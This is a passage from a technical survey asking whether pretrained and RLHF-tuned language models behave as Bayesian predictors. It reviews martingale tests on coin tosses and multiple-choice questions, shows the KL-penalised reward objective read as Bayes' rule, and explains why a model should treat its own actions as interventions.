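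Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because its behavior provides much less evidence than a person's, while its activations can be inspected completely. But they also show that probes can be badly misleading. Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, and the probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had some training on other negations.

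*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) sets a more demanding standard for use, under which the network's output must depend on the text through a representation of the process that generated the data. The urn's forecasts do depend on the evidence through its contents. But the contents summarize the evidence about the coin's bias and don't include the bias itself, so even in this case people could disagree about what they represent.

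Sprevak and Fallon report in *Intro to the Symposium* that John Krakauer and William Ramsey believe Pohl and colleagues exaggerate how much neuroscientists gain by talking of representations. The urn partly supports their objection, since the number of balls of each color explains every forecast, and calling the balls a representation improves none of the forecasts. But calling the balls a representation does help explain why these numbers, rather than others, predict a coin well. That explanation also suggests what to look for in a network with billions of weights, where nobody can count the balls.

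To apply the criteria to a language model, we have to pick a latent variable, such as whether a document's author is British or American. Suppose the two are equally common, and "colour" and "lorry" are each twenty times as common in British documents. After "colour", the odds should be 20 to 1 in favor of a British author. If "lorry" is independent evidence, they should rise to 400 to 1 when it appears. A set of directions in the activations would be a good candidate for the posterior if it tracked these odds whichever words supplied the evidence, and did so equally well in recipes and court reports. Among documents where it indicated an 80% probability of a British author, about 80% should have one. An American critic quoting a British novel would be a test case like the ripe green apple, because something that only detected British spellings would get the author wrong.

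The model would also have to use these directions. If a researcher reset the odds to even after "colour", the model should become more likely to write "truck", and if "lorry" then appeared, the odds should return to 20 to 1 rather than jump to 400 to 1. A model that stored only its best guess about the author, without the strength of the evidence, would fail this last test. The true odds for real documents depend on an enormous number of interacting clues, so the researcher can compare the activations only with an estimate. A model that passed for nationality might also fail for topic or for the author's honesty, so researchers would have to test for a posterior separately for each latent variable.

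## Do large pretrained models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Bayesian updating is much easier to test with a coin in a prompt than with a document's author, because anyone can compute what a Bayesian with a given prior would forecast after 50 tosses. Several groups have used such prompts to test large pretrained models, whose training data they could not choose. Their conclusions conflict, partly because they tested different consequences of Bayes' rule.

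### Why a Bayesian's forecast shouldn't drift

Falck and colleagues tested whether large models have the martingale property on exchangeable data, where the forecast for the next item should equal the forecast for any later one:

$$P(x_{n+1}=x\mid x_{1:n})=P(x_{n+k}=x\mid x_{1:n})$$

The right-hand side averages over all the items that could come in between. To estimate it, a researcher can have the model generate $k-1$ more items, record its forecast for the next item, and repeat this many times. The average of those forecasts should equal the model's forecast at the start.

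Under an exchangeable distribution, swapping the items at positions $n+1$ and $n+k$ doesn't change a sequence's probability. So, given the first $n$ flips, a head is as probable at position $n+1$ as at position $n+k$.

A model that fails the test changes its forecast, on average, when its own guesses are added to its input, even though they contain no information about the coin. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination". They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. If the forecasts drift as the model adds invented results, the forecast for a given patient depends on whether the model fills in that patient first or last.

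The equation needn't hold when the order of the data matters. If a Bayesian knows that a sequence alternates between heads and tails, they can forecast heads for one toss and tails for the next without breaking any rule of probability. A failed test therefore rules out a Bayesian who treats the items as exchangeable, but not one who suspects that their order matters. By de Finetti's theorem, the exchangeable case covers every prior over a fixed bias.

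### Coins, numbers and patients

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral with 7 billion parameters each, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of GPT-3 on three kinds of data. The first was tosses of a coin with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The second was numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1. The third was a list of patients, half with a fever, whose chance of having a certain disease was 0.7 with a fever and 0.3 without. They stated in each prompt that the data were independent and came from one distribution.

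For the coins and numbers, each model saw $n$ observations and generated 200 continuations of $m$ items. Two statistics check for the martingale property:

$$T_1=\operatorname{mean}_{i\le m/2}\,g(z_i)-\operatorname{mean}_{i>m/2}\,g(z_i),\qquad T_{2,k}\propto\operatorname{mean}(z_i z_{i+1})-\operatorname{mean}(z_i z_{i+k})$$

Here $z_i$ is the $i$th item of a continuation, each mean covers all the continuations, $\propto$ means "proportional to", and $g$ is the item itself or its square. $T_1$ compares the average in the first half of a continuation with that in the second half. $T_{2,k}$ compares how closely an item is related to the next item and to the item $k$ steps later. Both statistics should be close to zero.

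The second statistic detects failures that the first misses. The predictor that always gives the latest outcome a 2/3 probability of repeating is an example. If it starts with no data, each toss it generates has an even chance of being heads, so the two halves have the same average. But two adjacent tosses are both heads a third of the time, while two tosses far apart are both heads only about a quarter of the time.

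The third statistic measures uncertainty. For coins, it is the width of the range that contains the middle half of the fractions of heads across continuations. If the length of the continuations grows in proportion to the number of observed tosses, $n$, a Bayesian's range shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling $n$ halves it.

The limits on acceptable departures from zero came from running the same procedure on an exact Bayesian with a uniform prior. The choice of prior hardly mattered after 50 tosses. In one case, replacing the uniform prior with Beta(1,11) moved the limits by only about 0.0001.

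After 50 coin tosses, most models stayed within the limits when they continued the sequence for 25 more. GPT-4 was the main exception, failing for two of the three coins. Failures were more common with continuations of 100 tosses. Falck and colleagues also had Llama 2 and Mistral generate 1,000 tosses after 100 observations, and the forecasts kept drifting toward heads.

Failures on longer continuations are harder to interpret than failures on short ones. Falck and colleagues point out that a model might have a small chance of departing from the task at each step. If that chance is 1%, about 22% of continuations depart within 25 tosses and 63% within 100. A Bayesian predictor of text could also do this, since lists in real documents end or turn into something else.

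The results for normally distributed numbers are stronger evidence, because the models failed even on short continuations. With a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the martingale property in 50 numbers generated after 100 observations. GPT-3.5 passed that test, but its numbers had a variance of 0.71. A Bayesian's numbers should have a variance above 1, the variance of the source, because the Bayesian is also unsure of the mean. With a mean of zero, however, the models often passed on short continuations. Numbers also require more skill than coin flips, since a model has to write each one as several tokens. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on the patients, where each diagnosis was a single word.

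The uncertainty ranges of the largest GPT-3 and Mistral came close to the Bayesian ones, but those of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly as tosses accumulated. GPT-3.5's range was too narrow after few tosses and too wide after many. A strong prior near the true bias could explain the narrow early range, but it would also keep the range narrow later, so changing the prior doesn't make GPT-3.5's ranges consistent with Bayesian updating.

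After Falck and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of tosses from random coins, the model followed the martingale property more closely but still failed some of the checks. They conclude that in-context learning in large language models is not Bayesian.

### The price of order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that large models aren't exact Bayesian predictors of exchangeable data, but argue that this may matter little for prediction. A Bayesian's forecast for a coin doesn't depend on the order of the earlier tosses, while a transformer's usually does. Chlon and colleagues ask how much this dependence on order increases log loss.

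Let $b$ be the Bayesian forecast, $q_g$ the model's forecast when the examples come in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of the model's forecasts over orders. The expected extra loss from using one random order then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q_g)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim b}\big[\log\bar q(y)-\mathbb{E}_g\log q_g(y)\big]$$

The first part is the loss that would remain if the model averaged its forecasts over all orders. The second, $J$, is the extra loss from using a single order. It can't be negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

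Suppose the Bayesian forecast for heads is 0.6, and the model gives 0.7 with one order of the examples and 0.5 with another. The average equals the Bayesian forecast, so the first part is zero. The second is about 0.03 bits. An irrelevant change in order can therefore move a model's forecast by 20 percentage points while adding very little to its loss on each toss.

With 256 coin tosses in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024, had a log loss on the next toss that was 0.020 bits higher than a Bayesian predictor's. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the gap was 0.011 bits. With four possible symbols instead of two, the gaps were 0.039 and 0.022 bits.

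These losses are small compared with that of a constant forecast of 1/2, which would lose about 0.28 bits per toss relative to knowing the bias, for coins of uniformly random bias. Qwen2.5 has therefore learned most of what there is to learn. But the losses are large compared with the Bayesian's own loss from not knowing the exact bias, which is only about 0.003 bits per toss after 256 tosses. The larger model's extra loss is about four times that, and the smaller model's is about seven times.

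The figures also describe slightly adjusted versions of the models' forecasts. Chlon and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to cover only the allowed symbols, which made little difference because the models gave the others less than 0.1%. They then mixed in 1% of a uniform distribution, which kept the probability of each coin-toss outcome at 0.005 or above. This floor can add at most 0.0145 bits to the loss, but it can remove far more. If the Bayesian gives tails 1% and the model gives 0.01%, the loss is 0.052 bits without the floor and 0.003 with it. Chlon and colleagues describe the floored forecast as a separate predictor built from the model's forecast.

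After 256 tosses, counting the frequency of heads gives almost the same forecast as the Bayesian's, so a good match with the Bayesian is also weak evidence about a model's method. They therefore compared the models' forecasts, averaged over orders, with the Bayesian's and with the plain frequency at several prompt lengths. All the forecasts in this comparison had the same floor. The table gives the extra KL divergence from the frequency count. Its last column gives the share of prompts in which the count assigns zero probability to a possible outcome before the floor is applied.

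| Tosses in the prompt | Closer to the Bayesian by (7 billion) | Closer to the Bayesian by (14 billion) | Count rules out a possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.134 bits | 0.147 bits | 52% |
| 16 | 0.007 bits | 0.007 bits | 25% |
| 64 | 0.002 bits | 0.002 bits | 12% |
| 256 | under 0.001 bits | under 0.001 bits | 8% |

After four tosses, the models' forecasts are clearly closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequency, but the frequency is a weak comparison with so few tosses. After four heads, it gives heads a probability of 1, while the Bayesian forecast used in the comparison, with a Beta(1/2,1/2) prior, gives 0.9. Any method that gives tails some probability would do better than the frequency. The models were about as close to the rule that adds one to each count, which is itself the Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior. The comparison therefore supports the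 claim that the models make Bayesian-looking forecasts from short prompts, but it doesn't distinguish those forecasts from other cautious ways of smoothing a frequency.

Chlon and colleagues also changed the position information that Qwen2.5 receives with each token, so that positions restarted at every example. This cut the variance of its forecasts across orderings of the examples by a factor of 21, but raised its log loss by about 0.03 bits, probably because it had never trained with such positions. The experiment supports their view that order sensitivity and predictive loss are different things.

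Sensitivity to order increases a model's loss more on some tasks than on others. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, averaging the model's forecasts over 16 orders of the examples reduced the loss by only 0.003 bits per question. But when Qwen2.5 answered factual questions from a set of retrieved passages, averaging over orders of the passages reduced the loss by 0.15 bits per token, compared with 0.014 for Llama 3.1. No exact Bayesian forecast exists for these tasks, so these reductions measure only the loss due to order sensitivity.

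Chlon and colleagues prove a limit on how far forecasts from different orders can typically differ, given the average loss. At an average loss of 0.020 bits, the limit is about 17 percentage points, so forecasts can differ considerably even when the loss is small. A drug company that wants the same answer regardless of patient order could find a difference that large unacceptable.

### A biased start and a short memory

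In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the models' errors in predicting coin tosses to poor priors. They asked for the result of a toss in 50 different wordings, and every model favored heads before seeing any data. Adding a sentence that gave the coin's true bias had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%.

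Example tosses improved the forecasts more than descriptions did. For Llama 3.1, as few as three tosses in the prompt brought the forecasts much closer to the true bias, but some error remained even with 100. Among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, size made little difference, and the largest was somewhat worse at using the examples.

They then looked at how forecasts change from toss to toss, using sequences in which the first 50 tosses came from a coin with a 75% chance of heads and the next 50 from a coin with a 25% chance. An ordinary Bayesian who believes in a single bias keeps a count for each outcome and adds one to the right count after each toss. This fitted the models poorly. A version that first shrinks both counts by a factor $\gamma$ fitted much better:

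$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+[\text{heads}],\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+[\text{tails}],\qquad P(\text{heads next})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Each bracket is 1 if the toss had that outcome and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma=1$, this is the ordinary Bayesian update. The best-fitting $\gamma$ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1, 0.69 for Mistral and 0.33 for OLMoE, a small open model. The two counts can never total more than about $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly eight tosses for Llama 3.1 and one and a half for OLMoE.

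Gupta and colleagues describe this as local Bayesian updating with a slight discount, but for a coin with a fixed bias, the discount departs seriously from Bayes' rule. After 50 heads and then 50 tails, a Bayesian with a uniform prior forecasts heads with probability 1/2. With $\gamma=0.88$, the discounted forecast is about 0.002, or 0.998 if the tails come first. The discounted forecast also stays noisy however many tosses the predictor sees. For a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, it would typically be off by about 10 percentage points, compared with 4 for the Bayesian after 100 tosses. A poor prior can't fully explain the departure, because the discount makes the starting counts irrelevant after a few dozen tosses.

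However, a Bayesian who thinks the coin may change should discount old tosses, and in this experiment the coin did change. The fit can't show whether the models always discount old tosses at the same rate or discount them more when the evidence suggests a change. A more informative test would fit the discount factor on sequences from a single coin and check whether it is closer to 1 than in this experiment.

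A predictor with this discount would also pass a perfect version of the martingale test. If its forecast is $p$ and its counts add up to $S$, then $\alpha=pS$, and its expected forecast after the next toss is

$$\frac{\gamma pS+p}{\gamma S+1}=p$$

The average forecast of a model that discounts older tosses never drifts, although it depends strongly on the order of the tosses. Such a model would fail the uncertainty test. With $\gamma=0.88$, nearly every simulated continuation gets stuck on all heads or all tails within a few hundred tosses, even after thousands of observations that point to a bias of 0.6. A short memory could therefore be one reason uncertainty shrank too slowly in some of the older models. It can't explain the drift toward heads in long continuations, because discounting leaves the average forecast unchanged.

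### Tosses that look too random

Forecasts can also err in the opposite direction. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, asked GPT-3.5 and related models to simulate coins of 13 different biases, with 200 sequences of 50 tosses for each bias. The sequences contained fewer long runs than real tosses do, and the fraction of heads varied too little between sequences. People make the same mistakes when they invent coin tosses, which psychologists connect with the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after several heads.

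A simple rule reproduced part of this behavior. If the coin's probability of tails is $p$, the rule sets the probability of tails on the next toss to $2p$ minus the fraction of tails in the last five tosses, keeping the result between 0 and 1. For a fair coin with four tails in the last five tosses, the result is 0.2.

No prior over a fixed bias $\theta$ can produce such forecasts. Under any such prior, the probability of two heads is the average of $\theta^2$, which is at least the square of the average of $\theta$. Seeing heads therefore cannot lower the forecast for heads. A badly chosen prior cannot explain the failure, at least if the right comparison is with a Bayesian predicting a real coin.

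Bigelow and colleagues also gave the models repeating patterns, such as heads, tails, tails. GPT-3.5 at first continued as if the tosses were random, then switched quite suddenly to repeating the pattern. When they asked it whether a sequence was random, its answers switched in a similar way. They conclude that the model selects the single most probable hypothesis instead of averaging over several as the posterior predictive does.

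Sharp switches are weak evidence that a model selects a single hypothesis, because averaging over hypotheses can produce them too. Suppose a Bayesian starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of a fair coin over an exact repeating pattern. Each toss that fits the pattern doubles the odds for it, so the pattern's probability is about 6% after six tosses and 94% after fourteen. A model would have to switch faster than averaging predicts to show selection, and the predicted rate depends on a prior that nobody has measured.

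### Answering the same question again

In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues tested the martingale property on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to what people ask language models. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same question many times in a row, with the earlier answers kept in the context. They read each option's probability directly from the model's output instead of estimating it from samples.

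A model's own earlier answers contain no new information about the question, so under Bayes' rule its probabilities shouldn't change on average. In Kim and colleagues' Llama example, the probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then settled. The researchers compare this to the warm-up period of a simulation and suggest that the model reaches a stable belief once it has enough of its own answers in its context.

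A stable average doesn't show that the model has reached the right belief, or even kept the one it started with. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked directly but only 50% when Kim and colleagues took the most frequent answer in its long sequences. A model that mostly copied the frequencies in its context would also settle, at whatever values its first few answers happened to favor. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient.

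Two changes reduced the drift. The first was to ask the question several times separately and put those answers at the start of the sequence. With five such answers, accuracy on CommonsenseQA returned to 78%. The second was to fine-tune the model so that its early forecasts matched its later ones. The fine-tuned models drifted much less, and they drifted least when the separate answers were also added.

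Reducing the drift improved the forecasts by some measures. On CommonsenseQA, the log loss fell from 3.04 nats with direct questioning to 0.79 with both remedies. But with the five added answers alone, the stated probabilities matched the frequency of correct answers less closely than with direct questioning. Removing drift doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities, because a forecaster who always gives the same wrong probability also has the martingale property.

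### Reasoning that reinforces the first answer

The martingale property also has a version for a single claim, such as whether an event will happen. A Bayesian's prior probability for the claim equals the average of the posterior probabilities they might reach, each weighted by how likely they think they are to reach it. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and expects a poll to change that to either 0.8 or 0.2, they must think 0.8 is twice as likely as 0.2, because $\frac23\times0.8+\frac13\times0.2=0.6$. This version doesn't require exchangeable data.

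He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this to study models that reason in writing before they answer. A separate model, such as GPT-4o, read each piece of reasoning and rated the confidence it expressed from 0 to 1, at the beginning and at the end. Across many questions, they then fitted a line to the changes:

$$b_{\text{end}}-b_{\text{start}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,b_{\text{start}}+\text{error}$$

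The slope $\beta_1$ is the Martingale Score. If $\beta_1$ is 0.1 and $\beta_0$ is −0.05, an initial confidence of 0.8 rises by 0.03 on average, while one of 0.2 falls by 0.03. In this case, reasoning strengthens the model's initial belief, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

The study by He and colleagues tested GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Gemini models on forecasting questions, on opinions from a debate forum, and on whether a conference would accept a given paper. In some runs the model reasoned alone, and in others it debated a copy of itself. Entrenchment was widespread in all three areas and under different instructions. Where the researchers could check the answers, more entrenchment was associated with less accurate probabilities.

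The slope depends on how well calibrated a model's initial probabilities are, as well as on how well it updates. Bayes' rule makes the average change zero under the forecaster's own expectations, but the evidence in the experiment came from the world, which may not match them. Suppose a model is too cautious at first and gives 0.6 to claims that are true 80% of the time, and 0.4 to claims that are true 20% of the time. Perfect updating on good evidence would on average raise the first group's probabilities and lower the second's, producing a positive slope. But such updating would also make the final probabilities more accurate, so the link between entrenchment and lower accuracy in the experiment is evidence against this explanation.

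Errors in rating the first statement are also an unlikely explanation. If that rating is too high by chance, the measured change from start to end is too low, so random errors lower the slope. A rating model that scores longer text as more confident could still raise the slope, although He and colleagues got consistent results with several different raters.

### An exact structure or good forecasts?

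The dispute is partly about what "Bayesian" means. Falck and colleagues call a model Bayesian if all its forecasts fit together exactly, as if they came from one prior. Chlon and colleagues measure how much worse each forecast is than a Bayesian's. A model can fail the first standard and still come close to meeting the second. Several large models fail the tests of exact fit, and Qwen2.5, judged by log loss, forecasts coin flips almost as well as a Bayesian when prompts are long.

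Small errors on single forecasts can add up over a continuation. If Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters kept losing 0.020 bits per toss, it would lose 2 bits over 100 tosses, enough for its distribution over continuations to differ considerably from the Bayesian's. The model also conditions on its own earlier tosses when it generates a continuation, so an early error can lead to histories that the Bayesian would rarely produce and that a test of single forecasts covers little or not at all.

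Which meaning is more useful therefore depends on the task. Someone who needs one forecast from a fixed prompt can reasonably care only about log loss, but filling in missing patients or simulating continuations to recover a posterior requires the structure. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, gives the example of social scientists who use a model to invent survey respondents. She recommends generating each respondent without the earlier ones in the prompt, which avoids drift.

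Madden argues that a language model "does not maintain or update a posterior belief distribution" when it reads a prompt, partly because its weights are fixed. But fixed weights don't rule out a posterior over the source of the prompt, since it would be in the activations, which change as the model reads. The failed tests do show that, in the coin and number tasks, whatever the models update is not an exact posterior over the parameter the researchers had in mind.

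The models may still be Bayesian, but with a different prior from the one the tests assume. Ortega and colleagues' argument concerns the distribution of the training text, in which people made up most of the supposedly random coin tosses and lists rarely continue for a thousand items. A perfect predictor of such text might favor heads, avoid long runs and give recent items more weight, even after a sentence stating that the tosses are independent. To test this explanation, researchers would have to estimate the prior from the training text and predict the models' errors before measuring them.

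## Does the description hold for models tuned as assistants?

Most people use language models that developers have trained further after pretraining to answer questions instead of just continuing text. Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers and still minimizes log loss. The argument for a Bayesian predictor therefore still applies, with the example answers as the new data.

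Reinforcement learning usually follows and has a different objective. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of texts, and a second network learns to predict which one they prefer. That network scores the language model's outputs, and training adjusts the language model to raise the average score, or reward. A text can receive a high reward without being a likely continuation of the prompt.

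If training only maximized reward, the ideal model would put all its probability on the text with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and that researchers have seen models tuned for translation, summarization and storytelling lose fluency and variety in this way. Developers therefore commonly add a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

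### What the penalty preserves

Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the pretrained model gives to a whole text $x$, and let $r(x)$ be the reward for that text. Training with the penalty looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x\pi(x)\,r(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the pretrained model. Writing out the KL divergence and combining the two sums gives

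$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of $\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$ over all texts, which makes $\pi^*$ sum to one. As *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) explains in its version of this proof, $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the objective is highest when the divergence from $\pi^*$ is zero. The ideal tuned model is therefore the old distribution multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled.

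Suppose the pretrained model gives a blunt reply a probability of 0.8 and a polite reply 0.2, and the blunt reply earns a reward of 0 and the polite reply 1. With $\beta=1$, the blunt reply's weight stays at 0.8, while the polite reply's becomes $0.2\times e$, or about 0.54. Dividing by the total gives the polite reply a probability of 0.40. With $\beta=0.2$, the polite reply's weight becomes $0.2\times e^5$, or about 29.7, and its probability rises to 0.97.

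The penalty keeps the tuned model from always giving the polite reply. With $\beta=1$, always giving it would score −0.61, a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 1.61. Leaving the model unchanged would score 0.20, and the optimum scores 0.30.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The pretrained distribution is the prior, the evidence is that the text is good, and $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the likelihood. A likelihood can't exceed 1, so they require rewards of zero or less. Lowering the rewards in the example to −1 and 0 meets this requirement and leaves the optimum unchanged, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor. With $\beta=1$, the likelihoods are then 0.37 for the blunt reply and 1 for the polite one, and Bayes' rule gives the polite reply a probability of $0.2/(0.2+0.8\times0.37)$, which is 0.40 again.

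This reading is most natural when the reward is the logarithm of a probability, such as the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta=1$, the ideal tuned model is the pretrained model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Sampling from the pretrained model and keeping each text with the probability that it is inoffensive gives the same distribution without further training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adopts the same reading and adds that a strong penalty keeps the update small. It also observes that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

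The posterior here is a distribution over whole texts, given that they are good, rather than over the source of a prompt. Training conditions on the texts being good only once and stores the result in the weights, whereas a model would have to update a posterior over sources as it processes the prompt.

Describing tuning as a Bayesian update is informative only if someone specifies the reward in advance. Otherwise, we could define the reward as the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and almost any change to a model's distribution would count as a Bayesian update. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regularities in real training, such as the roughly linear growth of reward with the square root of the KL divergence. As in pretraining, a real network may not reach the ideal distribution.

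### No longer an estimate of how text runs

A tuned model still defines a distribution over sequences, but its next-token probabilities now depend on rewards. For the ideal tuned model, the probability of token $y$ after text $s$ is

$$\pi^*(y\mid s)=\pi_0(y\mid s)\;\frac{\mathbb E_0\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid sy\big]}{\mathbb E_0\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid s\big]}$$

where $\mathbb E_0$ is an average over the pretrained model's continuations. A token becomes more likely if the texts that follow it tend to earn high rewards.

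Before tuning, the 0.2 for the polite reply was an estimate that one in five such texts continue politely. The 0.97 after tuning doesn't estimate any frequency in the pretraining text. As a forecaster of that text, the tuned model would have an expected log loss on this choice about 3.5 bits higher than the pretrained model's.

If the pretrained distribution is a mixture of sources, we can still describe the ideal tuned model's forecasts as posterior predictives, because multiplying a mixture by $\exp(r/\beta)$ gives another mixture. Sources whose texts receive high rewards gain prior probability, and each source shifts toward its better-rewarded texts. However, the prior is no longer the frequency of each source in the training text, and the sources no longer match any group of real writers.

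### Why acting differs from predicting

An assistant's words also have effects, such as a user's reply or the result of a web search. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows that a model can predict an expert perfectly and still make mistakes when it acts in the expert's place.

In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. When the model sees the expert open box 1, Bayes' rule correctly gives

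$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid\text{opens 1})=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1$$

Now the model itself has to choose a box, with no information about where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being the expert's choice, so it picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it did with the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in the box it picked, even though its chance of winning is still 1/2.

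The expert's choice is evidence because it depends on where the prize is, but the model's choice doesn't depend on that. The correct calculation treats the model's action as an intervention, written $\text{do}(a)$. The model picks box 1 with probability 1/2 wherever the prize is, so the choice cancels out of Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid\text{do(open 1)})=\frac{\frac12\times\frac12}{\frac12\times\frac12+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac12$$

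What the model finds in the box is still ordinary evidence. For a situation $\theta$, an action $a$ and a resulting observation $o$, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),\qquad P(\theta\mid\text{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

Treating the action as an intervention removes the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, which measures how likely an informed expert would be to take that action.

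Leaving this factor in can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues describe a gambling machine with five levers, where the best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a model that imitates this expert pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that lever 3 is the best, relative to any other lever, to a third. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull also multiplies those odds by six, so overall they double. The probability that lever 3 is the best then rises from 0.20 to 0.33 instead of falling to about 0.08.

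They ran three simulations of 20 pulls for each way of updating. In one run where the model treated its pulls as evidence, it chose lever 3 for 19 of its 20 pulls and never tried the best lever, although it won only five times. Another of these runs also settled on a wrong lever. In all three runs where the model treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best lever by the end.

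Ortega and colleagues had already used this rule in 2019 for agents that learn to predict an expert's actions. Before each action, the agent in effect draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and does what the expert would do if that hypothesis were true. This strategy, called Thompson sampling, keeps the agent trying alternatives while the evidence is weak.

### Mistaking one's own words for evidence

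For language models, the hidden situation could be any information the writers of the training text had but the model lacks. Ortega and colleagues (2021) imagine a fast-food assistant that claims cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then goes back to cheeseburgers.

For example, suppose cheeseburgers and tacos are equally likely to be on the menu, and both staff and customers in the training text are right about the menu 95% of the time. The assistant chooses cheeseburgers at random and says they are on the menu. If it treats its own sentence as a statement by someone who has seen the menu, the odds in favor of cheeseburgers become 19 to 1, and the customer's correction returns the odds to even. If the assistant instead treats its sentence as an intervention, the correction makes tacos 95% likely.

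A model is sometimes right to condition on its own output. If a model writing a story happens to mention snow, the later sentences should fit a winter scene. The model's words settle what is true in the story, so conditioning on them gives the right distribution over stories. Conditioning is a mistake when the model's words can't affect the fact in question, such as what a restaurant serves.

Ortega and colleagues note that the error is small when the observations reveal the hidden situation well, as when the menu is in the prompt. To remove the error in training, they let the model choose its own action, then penalize it for giving low probability to the expert's action in the same situation. The expert must be available during training, because recordings don't show what the expert would have done after the model's choice.

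Reinforcement learning may also reduce the error, because a model that relies on its own guesses will lose reward if that leads to bad results. Mikulik and colleagues used rewards to train networks on bandit problems, and the networks did almost as well as an exact Bayesian agent. But Ortega and colleagues didn't test tuned language models, and rewards based on whether people like a reply may not penalize a confident guess.

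Training for reward doesn't always lead to Bayesian decisions either. An ideal Bayesian agent values an uncertain payoff by its average, so it is indifferent between receiving nothing for certain and having equal chances of winning and losing 1. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained agents to prefer one option over the other by changing how the training environment responded to them. For example, an agent learns to seek risks if something in its environment anticipates its plans and makes them more likely to succeed.

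### Answers that depend on a reasoning trace

Many assistants write out their reasoning before they answer. Let $q$ be the question, $z$ the reasoning trace and $a$ the answer. The probability of the answer is then a sum over all the traces the model might write:

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_z P(z\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,z)$$

Suppose 60% of the reasoning traces for an arithmetic question lead to 12 and 40% lead to 15. After each trace, the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the answer that trace led to and 0.01 to the other. The total probability of 12 is then $0.6\times0.99+0.4\times0.01$, or about 0.60. But a user who sees a single output sees a token probability of 0.99 for its answer, whether that answer is 12 or 15.

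A researcher has to estimate the 0.60 by running the model repeatedly and counting the answers, because no single output contains it and there are far too many possible traces to add up their probabilities. A hundred runs give an estimate that is typically off by about five percentage points. Korbak and colleagues mention self-consistency, which uses the distribution over answers by sampling several traces and taking the most common answer. They also cite work that treats generation in several steps as a model with latent variables. The trace would then be the latent variable, although the model itself generates it.

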